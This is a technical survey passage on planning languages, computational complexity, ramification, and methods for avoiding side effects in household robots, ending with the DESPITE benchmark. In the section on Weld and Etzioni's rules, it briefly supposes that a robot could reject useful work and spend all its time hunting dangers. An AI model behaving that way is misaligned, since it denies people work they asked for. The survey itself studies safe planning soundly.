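In *Let's Learn their Language?*, Hoffmann, Hermanns and colleagues propose that planning researchers model some problems directly in languages like JANI instead of adding dialects to PDDL. They are thinking of robots that work among people or other machines. Modelling these robots requires agents outside the planner's control, fixed routines with only a few points of choice, actions of random duration, and data structures such as arrays. In their comparison, JANI fully supports all four, RDDL fully supports only the first, and PPDDL fully supports none.

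One of their examples comes from aircraft assembly, where one person drives a rivet while another holds a tool against the far side, often in an awkward position. A robot could take over the second job. The human worker is modelled as an automaton that picks the next rivet at random and, with probability 0.01, starts a break. Break lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 300 time units. The robot can inspect earlier rivets during the break, but should be back when the worker returns. RDDL can represent a worker who makes random choices, but its time moves in equal steps, so the modeller would have to build random durations out of those steps.

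The other example is a drone that must avoid hitting drones it doesn't control. In JANI, an array records which positions are free, and a drone checks the relevant entry before it moves. PDDL authors usually represent coordinates as objects and pass them to each action as parameters. A drone that can move to any of 26 neighbouring positions in a 100 × 100 × 100 space then has about 26 million ground actions.

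Separate automata are also easy to replace. A safety engineer could replace the automaton for a person who stands still with one for a person who wanders, without changing the robot's part of the model.

The proposal has a serious weakness for robots with unreliable sensors. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that JANI does not include POMDPs, a gap it shares with PPDDL. They add that model checkers offer little support for several robots that each make their own decisions. Budde and colleagues do not expect anyone to write JANI files by hand, so people still need a more readable language on top. RDDL could be that language, but there is no established translator. The University of Twente has advertised *Translating RDDL to JANI* as a student project.

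Among the shared problems, planners generally did better on the planning problems, which is another reason for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend automata networks only as an alternative for suitable applications.

### Why not write an ordinary program?

Another option is to describe a robot's actions in a general programming language. *Towards Plug'n Play Task-Level Autonomy for Robotics Using POMDPs and Generative Models* (Wertheim, Suissa and Brafman, 2022) presents a system in which programmers document each robot skill with C++ code. The code draws a random next state, observation and reward, and a planner chooses actions by running the code many times.

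Wertheim and colleagues point out that RDDL has no loops, so it cannot directly describe sampling repeatedly until some condition holds, such as redrawing a dropped cup's position from a normal distribution until it lands on the table. They also mention that RDDL lacks random initial states, though an opening step can make up for this.

A modeler can also work around the missing loop by replacing it with a fixed number of draws and calculating the error. If each draw is acceptable half the time, the probability that ten draws all fail is 1/1,024. That is still a poor approximation if the owner's limit is one in a thousand, but twenty draws reduce the error to about one in a million.

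Code generated for a particular domain can also run faster than a general-purpose simulator. Wertheim and colleagues report that their generated code produced 452,000 samples per second, compared with 12,500 for a general-purpose RDDL simulator. A good estimate of a 0.001 risk requires 100,000 samples, which would take about 0.2 seconds with the generated code and eight seconds with the simulator. Software can generate such code from RDDL too, so the difference does not show that RDDL itself is slower.

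The main argument for a restricted language is that software can do more with the model than run it. From the RDDL formula for `contact'`, a program can work out which fluents contact depends on and calculate the exact probability of contact. With an arbitrary function, the program may only be able to sample outcomes. Even if 3,000 samples in a row showed no contact, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in a thousand. Wertheim and Brafman, who favour code for complex models, accept that code may be harder to understand and analyse. They note that planners' methods for estimating which actions are promising typically need a simple, declarative model.

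### What planning costs

A concise model can describe an enormous problem. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that when a model lists every state of an MDP separately, algorithms can find policies for many types of MDPs in polynomial time. Languages like PPDDL instead describe states through fluents, and *n* true-or-false fluents give 2ⁿ states.

Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that, for these compact models, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can then solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but no known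 algorithm is always fast.

These results assume that the planner observes the full state. The table adds the results that *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) proves or reports for planners that observe less. The limit *c* is a required probability of success strictly between 0 and 1.

| What the planner observes | Success with probability 1 | Success with probability at least c |
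|---|---|---|
| The full state | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Part of the state | Doubly exponential time | Undecidable |
| Nothing | Exponential memory | Undecidable |

The doubly exponential result is Rintanen's own. A planner that sees only part of the state has to track the set of states it might be in. Five true-or-false fluents give 32 states but 2³² sets of states, more than four billion.

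"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the problem is undecidable for planners that observe nothing. The result also applies to partial observability, because observing nothing is a special case of it. Their proof uses the fact that a longer plan may always raise the probability of success slightly, so there is no general limit on the length worth trying. The problem is decidable if the required probability is 1, because the planner then only needs to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of those.

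The problem remains undecidable with a stricter limit. An algorithm that could always decide whether a plan succeeds with probability at least 0.999 could also decide this for 0.9. To use it for 0.9, we can add a first action that leads straight to success with probability 0.99 and otherwise starts the original problem. The total probability of success then reaches 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999 exactly when the original probability reaches 0.9. The problem also remains undecidable with rewards instead of a goal, since Madani and colleagues proved undecidability for all the main ways of scoring a policy.

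If the robot always knows its true distance from the person, a planner can in principle determine whether any policy meets the owner's limit, but it may run out of time on a large model. Running out of time does not show that no safe policy exists. The robot still has to do something in the meantime, and even standing still needs its own safety check.

If the robot relies on its range sensor, the owner can make the question decidable by limiting the number of steps, as RDDL problems normally do. Battery life or the length of a working day provides a natural limit, although planning may still take far too long.

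The owner could also require that contact be impossible. Whether a plan meets this requirement doesn't depend on whether the robot slips one time in ten or three times in ten, as long as the model includes every possible outcome. But the requirement is often too strict. If the person might step forward at any time, even waiting next to them fails it.

Despite undecidability, a program can still check a particular finite plan by following all its possible outcomes and adding up their probabilities, as in the calculation that gave two advances a contact risk of 0.19. By checking longer and longer plans, it will eventually find a finite plan that meets the limit if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever without establishing that.

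## Indirect effects and unwanted side effects

When a planner adds up the probabilities of a plan's outcomes, it counts only the changes in its model, but actions often change things that nobody thinks of as their effects. Suppose a robot carries a tray with a cup of tea on it from the kitchen to the lounge. The cup's movement is an indirect effect, a change that follows from an action through a standing connection between fluents. If some tea spills onto the carpet, the spill is a side effect, a change that the action causes but that is not part of the goal.

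A change can be an indirect effect without being a side effect, or the reverse. If the goal is to have the cup in the lounge, the cup's movement is an indirect effect but not a side effect. If the robot pushes a chair out of its way, and the model lists the chair's movement as an effect of pushing, the chair's new position is a direct side effect. The model's author can deal with indirect effects by correcting the model. Side effects remain a problem even in a perfect model, because a planner ignores any predicted change that isn't covered by the goal or another rule.

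### One law about trays

Bacchus and colleagues note that Reiter's successor-state axioms do not allow for state constraints and rest on a completeness assumption, namely that whoever writes the axioms has listed every cause of change.

Let carry(x, p) be the action of carrying object *x* to place *p*. If carrying is the only listed way to move things, the axiom for location is:

```
At(x, p, do(a, s))  ≡
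      a = carry(x, p)
   ∨  [At(x, p, s)  ∧  ¬∃q. a = carry(x, q)]
```

The cup is on the tray, both are in the kitchen, and the robot performs carry(tray, lounge). According to the axiom, the tray is now in the lounge and the cup is not, because nobody carried the cup itself. Now add one obvious constraint, that whatever is on an object is in the same place as the object:

On(x, y, s) ∧ At(y, p, s) ⊃ At(x, p, s)

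No action has taken the cup off the tray, so the constraint implies that the cup is in the lounge. The model is now inconsistent. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a theorem prover could "prove" that any later move is safe.

Dropping the old axiom for the cup would remove the contradiction, but the constraint alone does not determine what happens. The cup might travel with the tray, or the robot might jerk the tray out from under it and leave the cup in the kitchen. Both results satisfy the constraint. Researchers call working out such indirect effects the ramification problem.

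One repair is to decide that the cup travels along and to write this into the axiom:

```
At(x, p, do(a, s))  ≡
      [∃y. a = carry(y, p)  ∧  (y = x  ∨  On(x, y, s))]
   ∨  [At(x, p, s)  ∧
       ¬∃y,q. a = carry(y, q)  ∧  (y = x  ∨  On(x, y, s))]
```

Carrying the tray now moves the objects on it, so the separate constraint is no longer needed. Bacchus and colleagues mention a method that compiles some forms of constraint into successor-state axioms in this way. The drawback is that the specification no longer contains the general law, so someone who later adds a trolley that can roll the tray about has to repeat the compilation. The new axiom also covers only objects directly on the tray. If the cup stands on a saucer, the saucer moves and the cup stays behind.

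Some hidden effects involve only one fluent. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a set of test questions for language models, gives the example of a truck that can be in only one place at a time, so its arrival in one city implies that it has left another.

### Derived predicates in PDDL

PDDL has a construct for changes that follow from other facts. A derived predicate is one whose truth the planner works out afresh in every state:

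```
(:derived (located ?x ?p)
  (or (standing-at ?x ?p)
      (exists (?y) (and (on ?x ?y) (located ?y ?p)))))
```

An object is located at a place if it stands there, or if it is on something located there. This definition is recursive, so it handles a stack of any height, such as a cup on a saucer on a tray. An action that carries the tray only has to change where the tray stands.

The 1998 version of PDDL included derived predicates, PDDL 2.1 dropped them, and PDDL 2.2 brought them back for the 2004 competition. *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) gave them a precise meaning and answered the objection that modelers could do without them by proving that any translation that removes them must, in the worst case, make either the model or its shortest plan exponentially larger. Conditional effects are easier to remove because plans then need to grow only polynomially.

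An electricity network is a practical example of indirect effects. Opening a switch may cut the power to distant lines, and working out which ones means tracing paths through the whole network. These effects are hard to write into the action for a single switch, but a short recursive definition can specify which lines are "fed".

Derived predicates have two limits that matter for safety. First, they depend only on the present state. If an author defines "the carpet is wet" as "the tray is tilted", the carpet becomes dry in the model as soon as the robot levels the tray. A lasting harm must therefore be an ordinary fact that an action's effect makes true. Second, PDDL 2.2 does not allow a derived predicate's definition to use the negation of another derived predicate, so an author cannot define "safe to tilt" as "nothing hot is above this object" if "above" is itself derived. The author can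 instead define the danger, "something hot is above this object", and make its absence a precondition of tilting.

*Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (Wang and Lee, 2019) points out that PPDDL has no such definitions. Someone writing a model in PPDDL can still use a conditional effect that moves everything on the tray. For taller stacks, they have to store "above" as ordinary facts and update these in every action that stacks or unstacks something.

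### Are indirect effects hard to represent in RDDL?

Wang and Lee also say that indirect effects are hard to represent in RDDL. They say this while presenting their own language, pBC+, which lets users state laws about fluents alongside actions with random outcomes.

For the tray, the claim is wrong:

```
tray-in-lounge' = tray-in-lounge | carry-tray;
cup-on-tray'    = cup-on-tray ^ ~take-cup;
cup-in-lounge'  = if (cup-on-tray') then tray-in-lounge'
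                  else cup-in-lounge;
```

pyRDDLGym's version of the language lets the next value of one fluent depend on the next value of another, so the cup's formula can refer to where the tray ends up. If the author later adds a person who can also move the tray, only the first formula changes. Intermediate fluents can also serve as derived predicates, and *RDDL Tutorial ICAPS 2018* (2018) lists this as one of their uses.

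Stacks are harder. The natural definition of "above" is:

```
above(?x, ?y) = on(?x, ?y) |
    exists_{?z: item} [on(?x, ?z) ^ above(?z, ?y)];
```

pyRDDLGym rejects this because it forbids formulas that depend on themselves. Taitler and colleagues explain that the software sorts all the formulas into an order of evaluation, which is impossible if there is a cycle. The author can avoid the cycle by building the relation in layers:

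```
above-2(?x, ?y) = on(?x, ?y) |
    exists_{?z: item} [on(?x, ?z) ^ on(?z, ?y)];
above-4(?x, ?y) = above-2(?x, ?y) |
    exists_{?z: item} [above-2(?x, ?z) ^ above-2(?z, ?y)];
```

Each layer doubles the height the model can handle, so seven layers are enough for a stack of a hundred objects. This is clumsier than a recursive definition. The model's author also has to fix a maximum height in advance, but a household robot is unlikely to reach it. Wang and Lee's claim therefore holds for recursive definitions but not for indirect effects in general.

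Wang and Lee's own example has three blocks in one of two rooms. A robot can stack blocks within a room or try to move a block to the other room, and a successful move also carries any blocks stacked above it. The best policy is to stack all three and move them once. In pBC+ the example has 44 states. Wang and Lee compare this with the 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to assign values to its 24 two-valued fluents.

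That comparison exaggerates the advantage over other languages. Twelve of the 24 fluents represent which blocks are clear or above others, and an author could make these derived predicates or intermediate fluents, which are not part of the state. The other twelve fluents have 4,096 combinations of values, but most are impossible, such as those where two blocks are each on top of the other. A planner that explores outward from a possible state with correct action descriptions never reaches them. The pBC+ system itself spends most of its running time listing all the valid states before planning. It took three seconds for three blocks and over ten minutes for five, and with six it had not finished building the MDP after an hour.

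### The qualification problem

The list of preconditions can be incomplete too. Bacchus and colleagues treat an action's preconditions, such as their three conditions for picking up an object, as "necessary and sufficient". But a light mug within reach may be glued to the shelf, the gripper may be greasy, or a child may be holding the handle. However many conditions the author adds, there will be others, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

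In a probabilistic planning language, the author can take a shortcut by giving every grasp a 3% chance of failure to cover all the unlisted causes. That rate may be right on average, but the model then treats each attempt as independent. If a mug is glued down, the robot keeps pulling at it because the model still gives the next attempt a 97% chance of success after two failures.

A hidden fluent for "stuck" works better, as a hidden offset did for the range sensor. Suppose that 1% of mugs are stuck and that grasping any other mug fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is again about 3%, but the probability that the mug is stuck rises to about a third after one failure and to 96% after two.

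Defaults make the list easier to revise. In pBC+, an author can state that a mug is liftable by default and add exceptions later without rewriting the original rule, but someone still has to discover the exceptions.

Preconditions of this kind describe what is physically possible, so adding more of them would not make the robot safe. For example, a robot can lower a heavy tray onto someone's hand. To forbid this, the author has to add a rule meant to prevent harm.

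### Dont-disturb and restore

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two kinds of rule for handling unwanted side effects. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper's examples are more ordinary: a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway, and a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

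Under the rule dont-disturb(C), if condition C holds for some object at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. The weaker rule restore(C) requires only that if C held at the start, it holds again when the plan finishes, unless the goal itself requires otherwise. With restore, a robot may open a drawer as long as it closes the drawer afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni give dont-disturb rules priority over the goal, and the goal priority over restore rules. The planner must therefore refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb rule, but the robot delivers the tea even if it has to leave a drawer open.

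Both rules compare the world with its state when the robot received the order. If a vase is already broken, dont-disturb(intact(x)) does not require the robot to mend it. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule. Weld and Etzioni note that any set of these rules is consistent as a result, which is not true of rules that require certain conditions to hold outright.

The formal definition protects a condition only if it was true at the start. A single rule "the vase and the window are both intact" therefore gives no protection if the vase is already broken, and the robot could then break the window. Separate rules for the vase and the window avoid this.

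#### How the planner enforces them

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb rule. Suppose that carrying the tray has a conditional effect: *when* the cup is full, the carpet gets wet. The rule is that every carpet that is dry or covered must remain dry or covered. The planner has four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** If the carpet was already wet at the start, the effect does no new damage and the planner can add the action.
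- **Confront.** The planner can make the effect's condition false by adding a new subgoal, to empty the cup before carrying the tray.
- **Evade.** The rule also allows a wet carpet if it is covered, so the planner can have the robot lay down a sheet first.
- **Refuse.** Otherwise, the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Confronting works only for conditional effects. In Weld and Etzioni's example, deleting a file always removes it, so the planner must either back it up first or refuse to delete it.

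Effects can also be universal, as in "everything on the tray falls off". For restore rules, the planner turns such an effect into a separate cleanup goal for each object that was in its proper place at the start. It plans for the main goal first, then adds the cleanup. Cleaning up can also make a mess, as when wiping the counter sends crumbs onto the floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions in the same way.

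Each check takes little computation. The number of comparisons grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the rules, so checking an action with 20 effects against rules with ten conditions takes about 200 comparisons. But the planner may have to search much longer for a safe plan, or may never stop.

The two-stage method can also miss a tidy plan, because the planner does not go back and choose a cleaner action if its first choice makes a mess that cannot be cleaned up. Weld and Etzioni report that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. Injuries are often irreversible, so preventing them requires dont-disturb rules. A restore rule would also let a robot block a fire exit for an hour if it cleared the exit before finishing.

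#### What the rules assume

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that its actions have certain effects, and that nothing else changes the world. They also ban general laws about fluents, a restriction they call unpalatable but standard, so each action has to list every change it causes. The planner can therefore detect a threat to an object such as a cup only if whoever wrote the action descriptions has already solved the ramification problem by working out the actions' indirect effects by hand.

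Each assumption matters for the robot that approaches a person. The rule "do not make contact true" is easy to write, and if slips are possible, an author could extend it to cover every possible outcome of an action. From distance 2, the extended rule would forbid "advance", which might move the robot two cells, but allow "creep", which always moves it one. If the person might step forward, however, any rule that requires contact to be impossible is too strict.

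Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni consider giving each rule an extra argument that names whose actions the rule covers, so that a robot could also try to stop other people from breaking it. They expect users would find this extremely annoying. A robot with incomplete information might also reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

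### Leaving other agents able to act

Dont-disturb rules require someone to say in advance what must not change. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, look for ways to limit side effects without such a list. They define three kinds for classical planning:

- A **fluent side effect** is a fact that has a different value at the end of the plan than at the start, although the goal did not ask for the change.
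- A **goal side effect** occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can no longer reach it afterwards.
- A **policy side effect** occurs when another agent can no longer reach its goal by following its existing policy, even if some other way remains.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can enter an oily cell. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a better plan uses this ability to block only one goal. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but by a different route.

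Klassen and colleagues find such plans by translating the problem into one in which actions have costs. To minimise fluent side effects, they add two actions for each fact that the goal does not mention. One has zero cost but can be used only if the fact has its original value, and the other has a cost of 1 and can be used only if the value has changed. After reaching the original goal, the planner has to use one of them for every such fact, so the lowest-cost plan changes as few of these facts as possible.

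For goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the state once the robot has finished. It then tries to reach each possible goal using the other agents' actions, returning to the saved state after each attempt. It incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up on, and the penalties can reflect how likely or how important each goal is.

The table below shows three of their twelve test problems. In the second, robots paint floor tiles, and in the third they move crates in a warehouse.

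| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with the fewest changes | Plan that protects goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals (3 goals) | 17 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 13 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| Floor tiles (2 goals) | 6 facts changed, none blocked | 2 facts changed, 1 goal blocked | None blocked |
| Warehouse (4 goals) | 14 facts changed, 2 goals blocked | 10 facts changed, none blocked | None blocked |

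The number of facts changed is therefore a poor measure of harm. Minimizing it did not help the animals, and on the floor tiles it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable. A robot that minimized this number could injure someone, because bumping into a person changes one fact and moving two chairs out of the way changes two. Klassen and colleagues suggest that some facts could be given more weight, but someone has to supply the weights.

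Protecting goals worked better but took longer. Planning for the truck took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The ordinary plans blocked at least one goal in only five of the twelve problems, so there was limited room for improvement.

These definitions also depend only on the state after the plan has finished. They assume that the other agents wait until then, so a robot that blocks a corridor while people are trying to use it counts as causing no side effect if it moves away at the end. They also assume that actions have deterministic effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box, scratching the wall in 20% of slips. If it slips on 10% of pushes, each push has a 2% chance of leaving a scratch, and the chance of at least one scratch after 50 pushes is 64%.

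### Side effects on what people know

An action can endanger someone by changing only their beliefs. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes a kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. If a robot knocks the sign over, the floor is no wetter, but the next person to come in assumes it is dry and slips.

In one experiment, simulated robots were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy through trial and error. One robot received an extra reward based on how well a human could do afterwards, given what the human had seen. It walked around a wet-floor sign, which took two extra steps, and the human avoided a penalty of 10 for slipping. A second robot received a similar reward, calculated as if the human could see everything. It knocked the sign over, because someone who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need a sign.

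In another test, an open cupboard revealed expired food. The human correctly believed the cupboard held food, ate it and became ill. Only the robot whose reward took account of what the human could see closed the door. Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand, and learning them from real people remains an open problem.

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, bring beliefs into symbolic planning. Their translation creates a fluent for each relevant belief, such as "Bob believes that the floor is dry", and a classical planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies as many preferences about beliefs as possible. In one problem, eight agents can move around and share secrets. Without preferences, the shortest plan found had four actions. With a preference for true beliefs, the planner found a 19-action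 plan that satisfied 63 of the 128 preferences. The maximum is 64, because nobody can believe both a statement and its opposite. These beliefs have no degrees, unlike those in the probabilistic situation calculus, so the method cannot represent someone who is 90% sure that the floor is dry.

### Harm outside the vocabulary

All these methods are limited by what the model can represent. For example, a planner cannot compare the number of broken vases before and after a plan if the model has no fluent for "broken". Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) acknowledge this limitation in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, noting that a goal cannot directly include avoiding a side effect that the vocabulary cannot represent.

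Protecting what people can do might also protect the objects they use. For example, nobody can drink from a broken cup, so a planner that keeps "drink tea" achievable might protect the cup without any rule about breakage. This works only if the planner's model distinguishes a broken cup from a whole one, because the planner uses that model to check whether the goal is achievable. Otherwise, in the model, people can still drink from the cup after the robot has dropped and broken it.

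Klassen and colleagues place more hope in models learned from data because these may have much larger vocabularies than people would write by hand. Such a model could contain a fluent for the vase even if the person who set the goal never thought of it, although learned models can also omit effects. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider some incompleteness inevitable because there are practical limits to how precisely anyone can model the world.

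People can supply some of the information the model lacks. Klassen and colleagues discuss an existing method that generates several different plans and lets the user choose. A user who sees that one route passes a sleeping dog can pick another, even if the model doesn't represent dogs. This is the only one of these approaches that can prevent a harm the first time without the model representing any part of it. It takes human effort for each plan and depends on the user noticing the danger.

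Feedback after the event requires less attention. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* points out that a robot may detect a scratch on the wall but have no information that scratches are bad. If a person tells it so, observing the conditions that led to the scratch may be enough. The model then needs fluents only for the circumstances in which the harm occurs, not for the harm itself.

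This works well if the model's vocabulary includes those circumstances. Suppose people object whenever the robot carries hot tea past a child, but the model has no fluent for temperature. The robot cannot tell hot cups from cold ones, so it can either stop carrying cups past children or keep carrying some that could scald them.

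## Safety rules on states and on whole plans

Suppose a household robot's model has every fluent it needs, including where each knife is and which surfaces a child can reach. The owner wants the robot never to leave a knife within a child's reach. The model's author could write this rule as a precondition, an RDDL state invariant, a PDDL3 constraint on the whole plan, or a counter that goes up when something dangerous happens. None of these involves probability, and each misses different cases.

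### A stronger precondition

The simplest approach is to add the rule to the action that puts things down:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x - item ?y - surface)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x)
                     (not (and (sharp ?x) (child-near ?y))))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (not (holding ?x)) (gripper-empty)))
```

If a child is near the table, the planner can use this action to put a spoon there but not a knife. But the robot can still create the same hazard by rolling the child's high chair up to a table that already has a knife on it. To prevent this, the author has to add a matching condition to every other action that moves knives, children or furniture. The precondition also does nothing about a knife that was lying next to the child before the robot arrived.

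*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents built on large language models, describes how a safeguard can block unsafe single actions and still leave the task as a whole unsafe. Opening the knife drawer is harmless if no child is in the kitchen, and bringing the child in for lunch is harmless if the drawer is closed. But if a robot opens the drawer and then brings the child in, it seats the child next to an open drawer of knives.

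Writing a safety rule as a precondition also makes it unclear why the planner found no plan. If the rule excludes every plan, the planner reports that the problem has no solution, just as it would if the knife were too heavy to lift.

### An invariant that stops the simulator

RDDL lets the author state the rule once, for all actions:

```
state-invariants {
    forall_{?k: knife, ?s: surface}
        [~(on(?k, ?s) ^ child-near(?s))];
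};
```

pyRDDLGym checks invariants in the initial state and after every step, whatever caused the change, so this version catches the high chair too. It even catches a child who walks up to the table in the same step as the robot puts the knife down. A precondition cannot do that, because it refers only to the state before the step.

An invariant tests the model by checking a property that the model's author expects always to hold, such as that no knife is in two places at once. If an invariant fails, the simulator should exit, because the model contains a mistake. A knife next to a child, however, is a situation that can happen, and a planner has to be able to consider it in order to avoid it. If an invariant rules it out, the simulation stops when it occurs and gives the planner no penalty to weigh.

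pyRDDLGym's termination conditions are closer to what the owner needs, because they treat the state that ends a run as a valid one. The documentation gives the example of hitting a wall. However, ending the run is not a penalty in itself. Suppose each step costs 1, and putting the knife away in a drawer earns 5 and also ends the run. If that takes eight steps, the total is −3. If the robot instead puts the knife down next to the child after two steps, the run ends with a total of −2, so the planner prefers the hazard. The author has to add a separate penalty to the reward formula.

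### Constraints on the whole plan

Gerevini and Long defined PDDL 3.0 in 2005. It has a separate field for constraints on the sequence of states that a plan passes through:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?x - knife ?y - surface)
            (not (and (on ?x ?y) (child-near ?y))))))
```

Unlike an RDDL invariant, this constraint is part of the planning problem. A planner that supports it searches for a plan in which the condition holds in every state. `always` is one of several operators. The table gives the main ones, where p and q are conditions and t is a time.

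| Constraint | What it requires | A use in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| `(always p)` | p holds in every state | The knife is never on a surface near the child |
| `(at end p)` | p holds in the last state | The knife may lie there briefly |
| `(sometime p)` | p holds in at least one state | The robot checks the drawer's lock at some point |
| `(sometime-before p q)` | If p ever holds, q held in an earlier state | The drawer is locked before the child comes in |
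| `(at-most-once p)` | p holds for at most one unbroken stretch | The knife leaves the drawer only once |
| `(within t p)` | p holds in some state by time t | The knife is in the drawer within a minute |
| `(always-within t p q)` | Whenever p holds, q holds within time t | A knife near the child is out of reach again within five seconds |

To use these operators, the author must decide what "leave" means. Suppose a robot with one gripper is holding a knife in front of a closed drawer. It has to put the knife down to open the drawer, and the only free surface is the table where a child is sitting. Under `always`, no plan exists. Under `at end`, the robot may leave the knife on the table for any length of time, provided it puts the knife away before the plan ends. `always-within` limits how long the child is exposed to the knife.

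`sometime-before` is easy to misuse. The later event comes first in the formula, so an author who swaps the two conditions requires the opposite order. The operator requires only that the second condition, q, was true at some earlier moment. If the robot locks the drawer, unlocks it again and then lets the child in, the plan still satisfies the constraint in the table. To keep the drawer locked while the child is in the kitchen, the author needs `always` with the condition "the child is not in the kitchen, or the drawer is locked".

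In a plan with one action at a time, every state except the last comes just before an action, so an author could replace `always` by adding its condition to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. If the knife is next to the child at the start, `always` therefore blocks every action, including the one that would take the knife away. `always-within` avoids this. A dont-disturb rule would let the robot act, but would not require it to remove the knife.

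PDDL3 constraints apply only to the states before and after each action. If "carry the knife to the drawer" is a single action, the blade can pass close to a child's face without violating any of these constraints. Rules about the movement itself need a notation for continuous time, such as signal temporal logic.

### A danger counter

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* uses a method that works without PDDL3: certain actions increase its danger fluent, a counter, under certain conditions. For `put-down`, the author removes the safety condition from the precondition and adds this to the effect:

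```
(when (and (sharp ?x) (child-near ?y))
      (increase (danger) 1))
```

In general, each dangerous action *a* has a danger condition c and an increment δ. If dᵢ is the counter after the plan's *i*-th action, then

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if the *i*-th action is *a* and c held just before it, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A plan of *n* actions is safe if it is executable, reaches the goal and ends with dₙ ≤ d_max. Usually the counter starts at 0 and d_max is set to 0, so a single danger makes the plan unsafe. A higher limit would allow a few minor dangers.

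Unlike a precondition, the counter does not prevent the action, so the planner can examine a dangerous plan and the author can give some dangers more weight than others. But the counter changes only when the robot performs an action that the author has annotated, so moving the high chair again goes uncounted. It also records events without measuring how long they last, so a knife left on the table for a second counts the same as one left there all day.

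The formalism also allows negative increments for actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill. This is reasonable if the spill has not hurt anyone. But because the safety test uses only the final total, a robot that scalds someone (+1) and then mops the floor (−1) ends with a total of 0 and passes. An author who uses negative increments should keep a separate counter for harm that no later action can undo.

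The table compares the four methods. It assumes that the author has added the precondition and the counter only to `put-down`.

| Situation | Precondition | RDDL invariant | PDDL3 `always` | Danger counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts the knife next to the child | Blocks the action | Stops the simulator | Excludes the plan | Adds 1 |
| The robot moves the child next to the knife | No response | Stops the simulator | Excludes the plan | No response |
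| The knife is next to the child at the start | No response | Stops the simulator | Excludes every plan | No response |
| The child walks up to the knife | Not in the model | Stops the simulator | Not in the model | Not in the model |

The last row assumes an ordinary PDDL model, in which nothing moves unless the robot acts.

### Impossible actions and harmful actions

Using preconditions for safety also obscures the difference between actions the robot cannot perform and actions it should not perform. A plan with an impossible step fails at that step, but the robot can carry out a harmful action, and putting the knife down next to the child may even achieve its goal.

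The difference matters when researchers count errors. Three papers by overlapping groups of researchers use an automatic checker to find errors in plans written by language models, but each handles the difference in its own way.

- *SafeGen-LLM* treats breaking a stated safety rule as worse than violating a precondition, because a violated precondition does not necessarily lead to an unsafe state.
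- Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, reverse this order, partly because a plan with an impossible step has no complete sequence of states to check.
- Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use the single label "unsafe" for both.

SafeGen-LLM's order seems more sensible for safety. In SLoSa's training, a plan that breaks a safety rule scores between −0.6 and −0.4, and one that violates a precondition scores between −0.9 and −0.7. Leaving a knife next to a child would therefore score better than trying to open a drawer that is already open. However, attempting an impossible step can also cause harm on a real robot. For example, a robot that tries to put a block where there is already another one may knock over the stack.

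### DESPITE: planning without a list of dangers

The danger counter comes from DESPITE, a benchmark published in April 2026 that tests whether language models avoid dangers that nobody has pointed out. In one example, the model is instructed to put down a knife with a child nearby. It receives an ordinary PDDL problem, including the fact that the child is near the table, but not the counter or the danger conditions, so it has to infer that the knife belongs in a drawer.

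DESPITE has 12,279 tasks, based on three collections of household tasks, a database of social norms, and records of injuries from US emergency departments. A language model turned each source entry into a planning problem that includes a danger, for about one cent per finished task. Planning software then had to find both a safe plan and an unsafe one for each problem. Of 33,728 generated tasks, 46% failed the automated checks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest.

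In this procedure, existing planners find a safe plan for every task once the danger conditions are in the model, so the tasks are not especially hard as planning problems. The language models' difficulty is in recognising the danger.

The researchers tested 23 language models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. They ran the five proprietary models in November 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. They used these measures:

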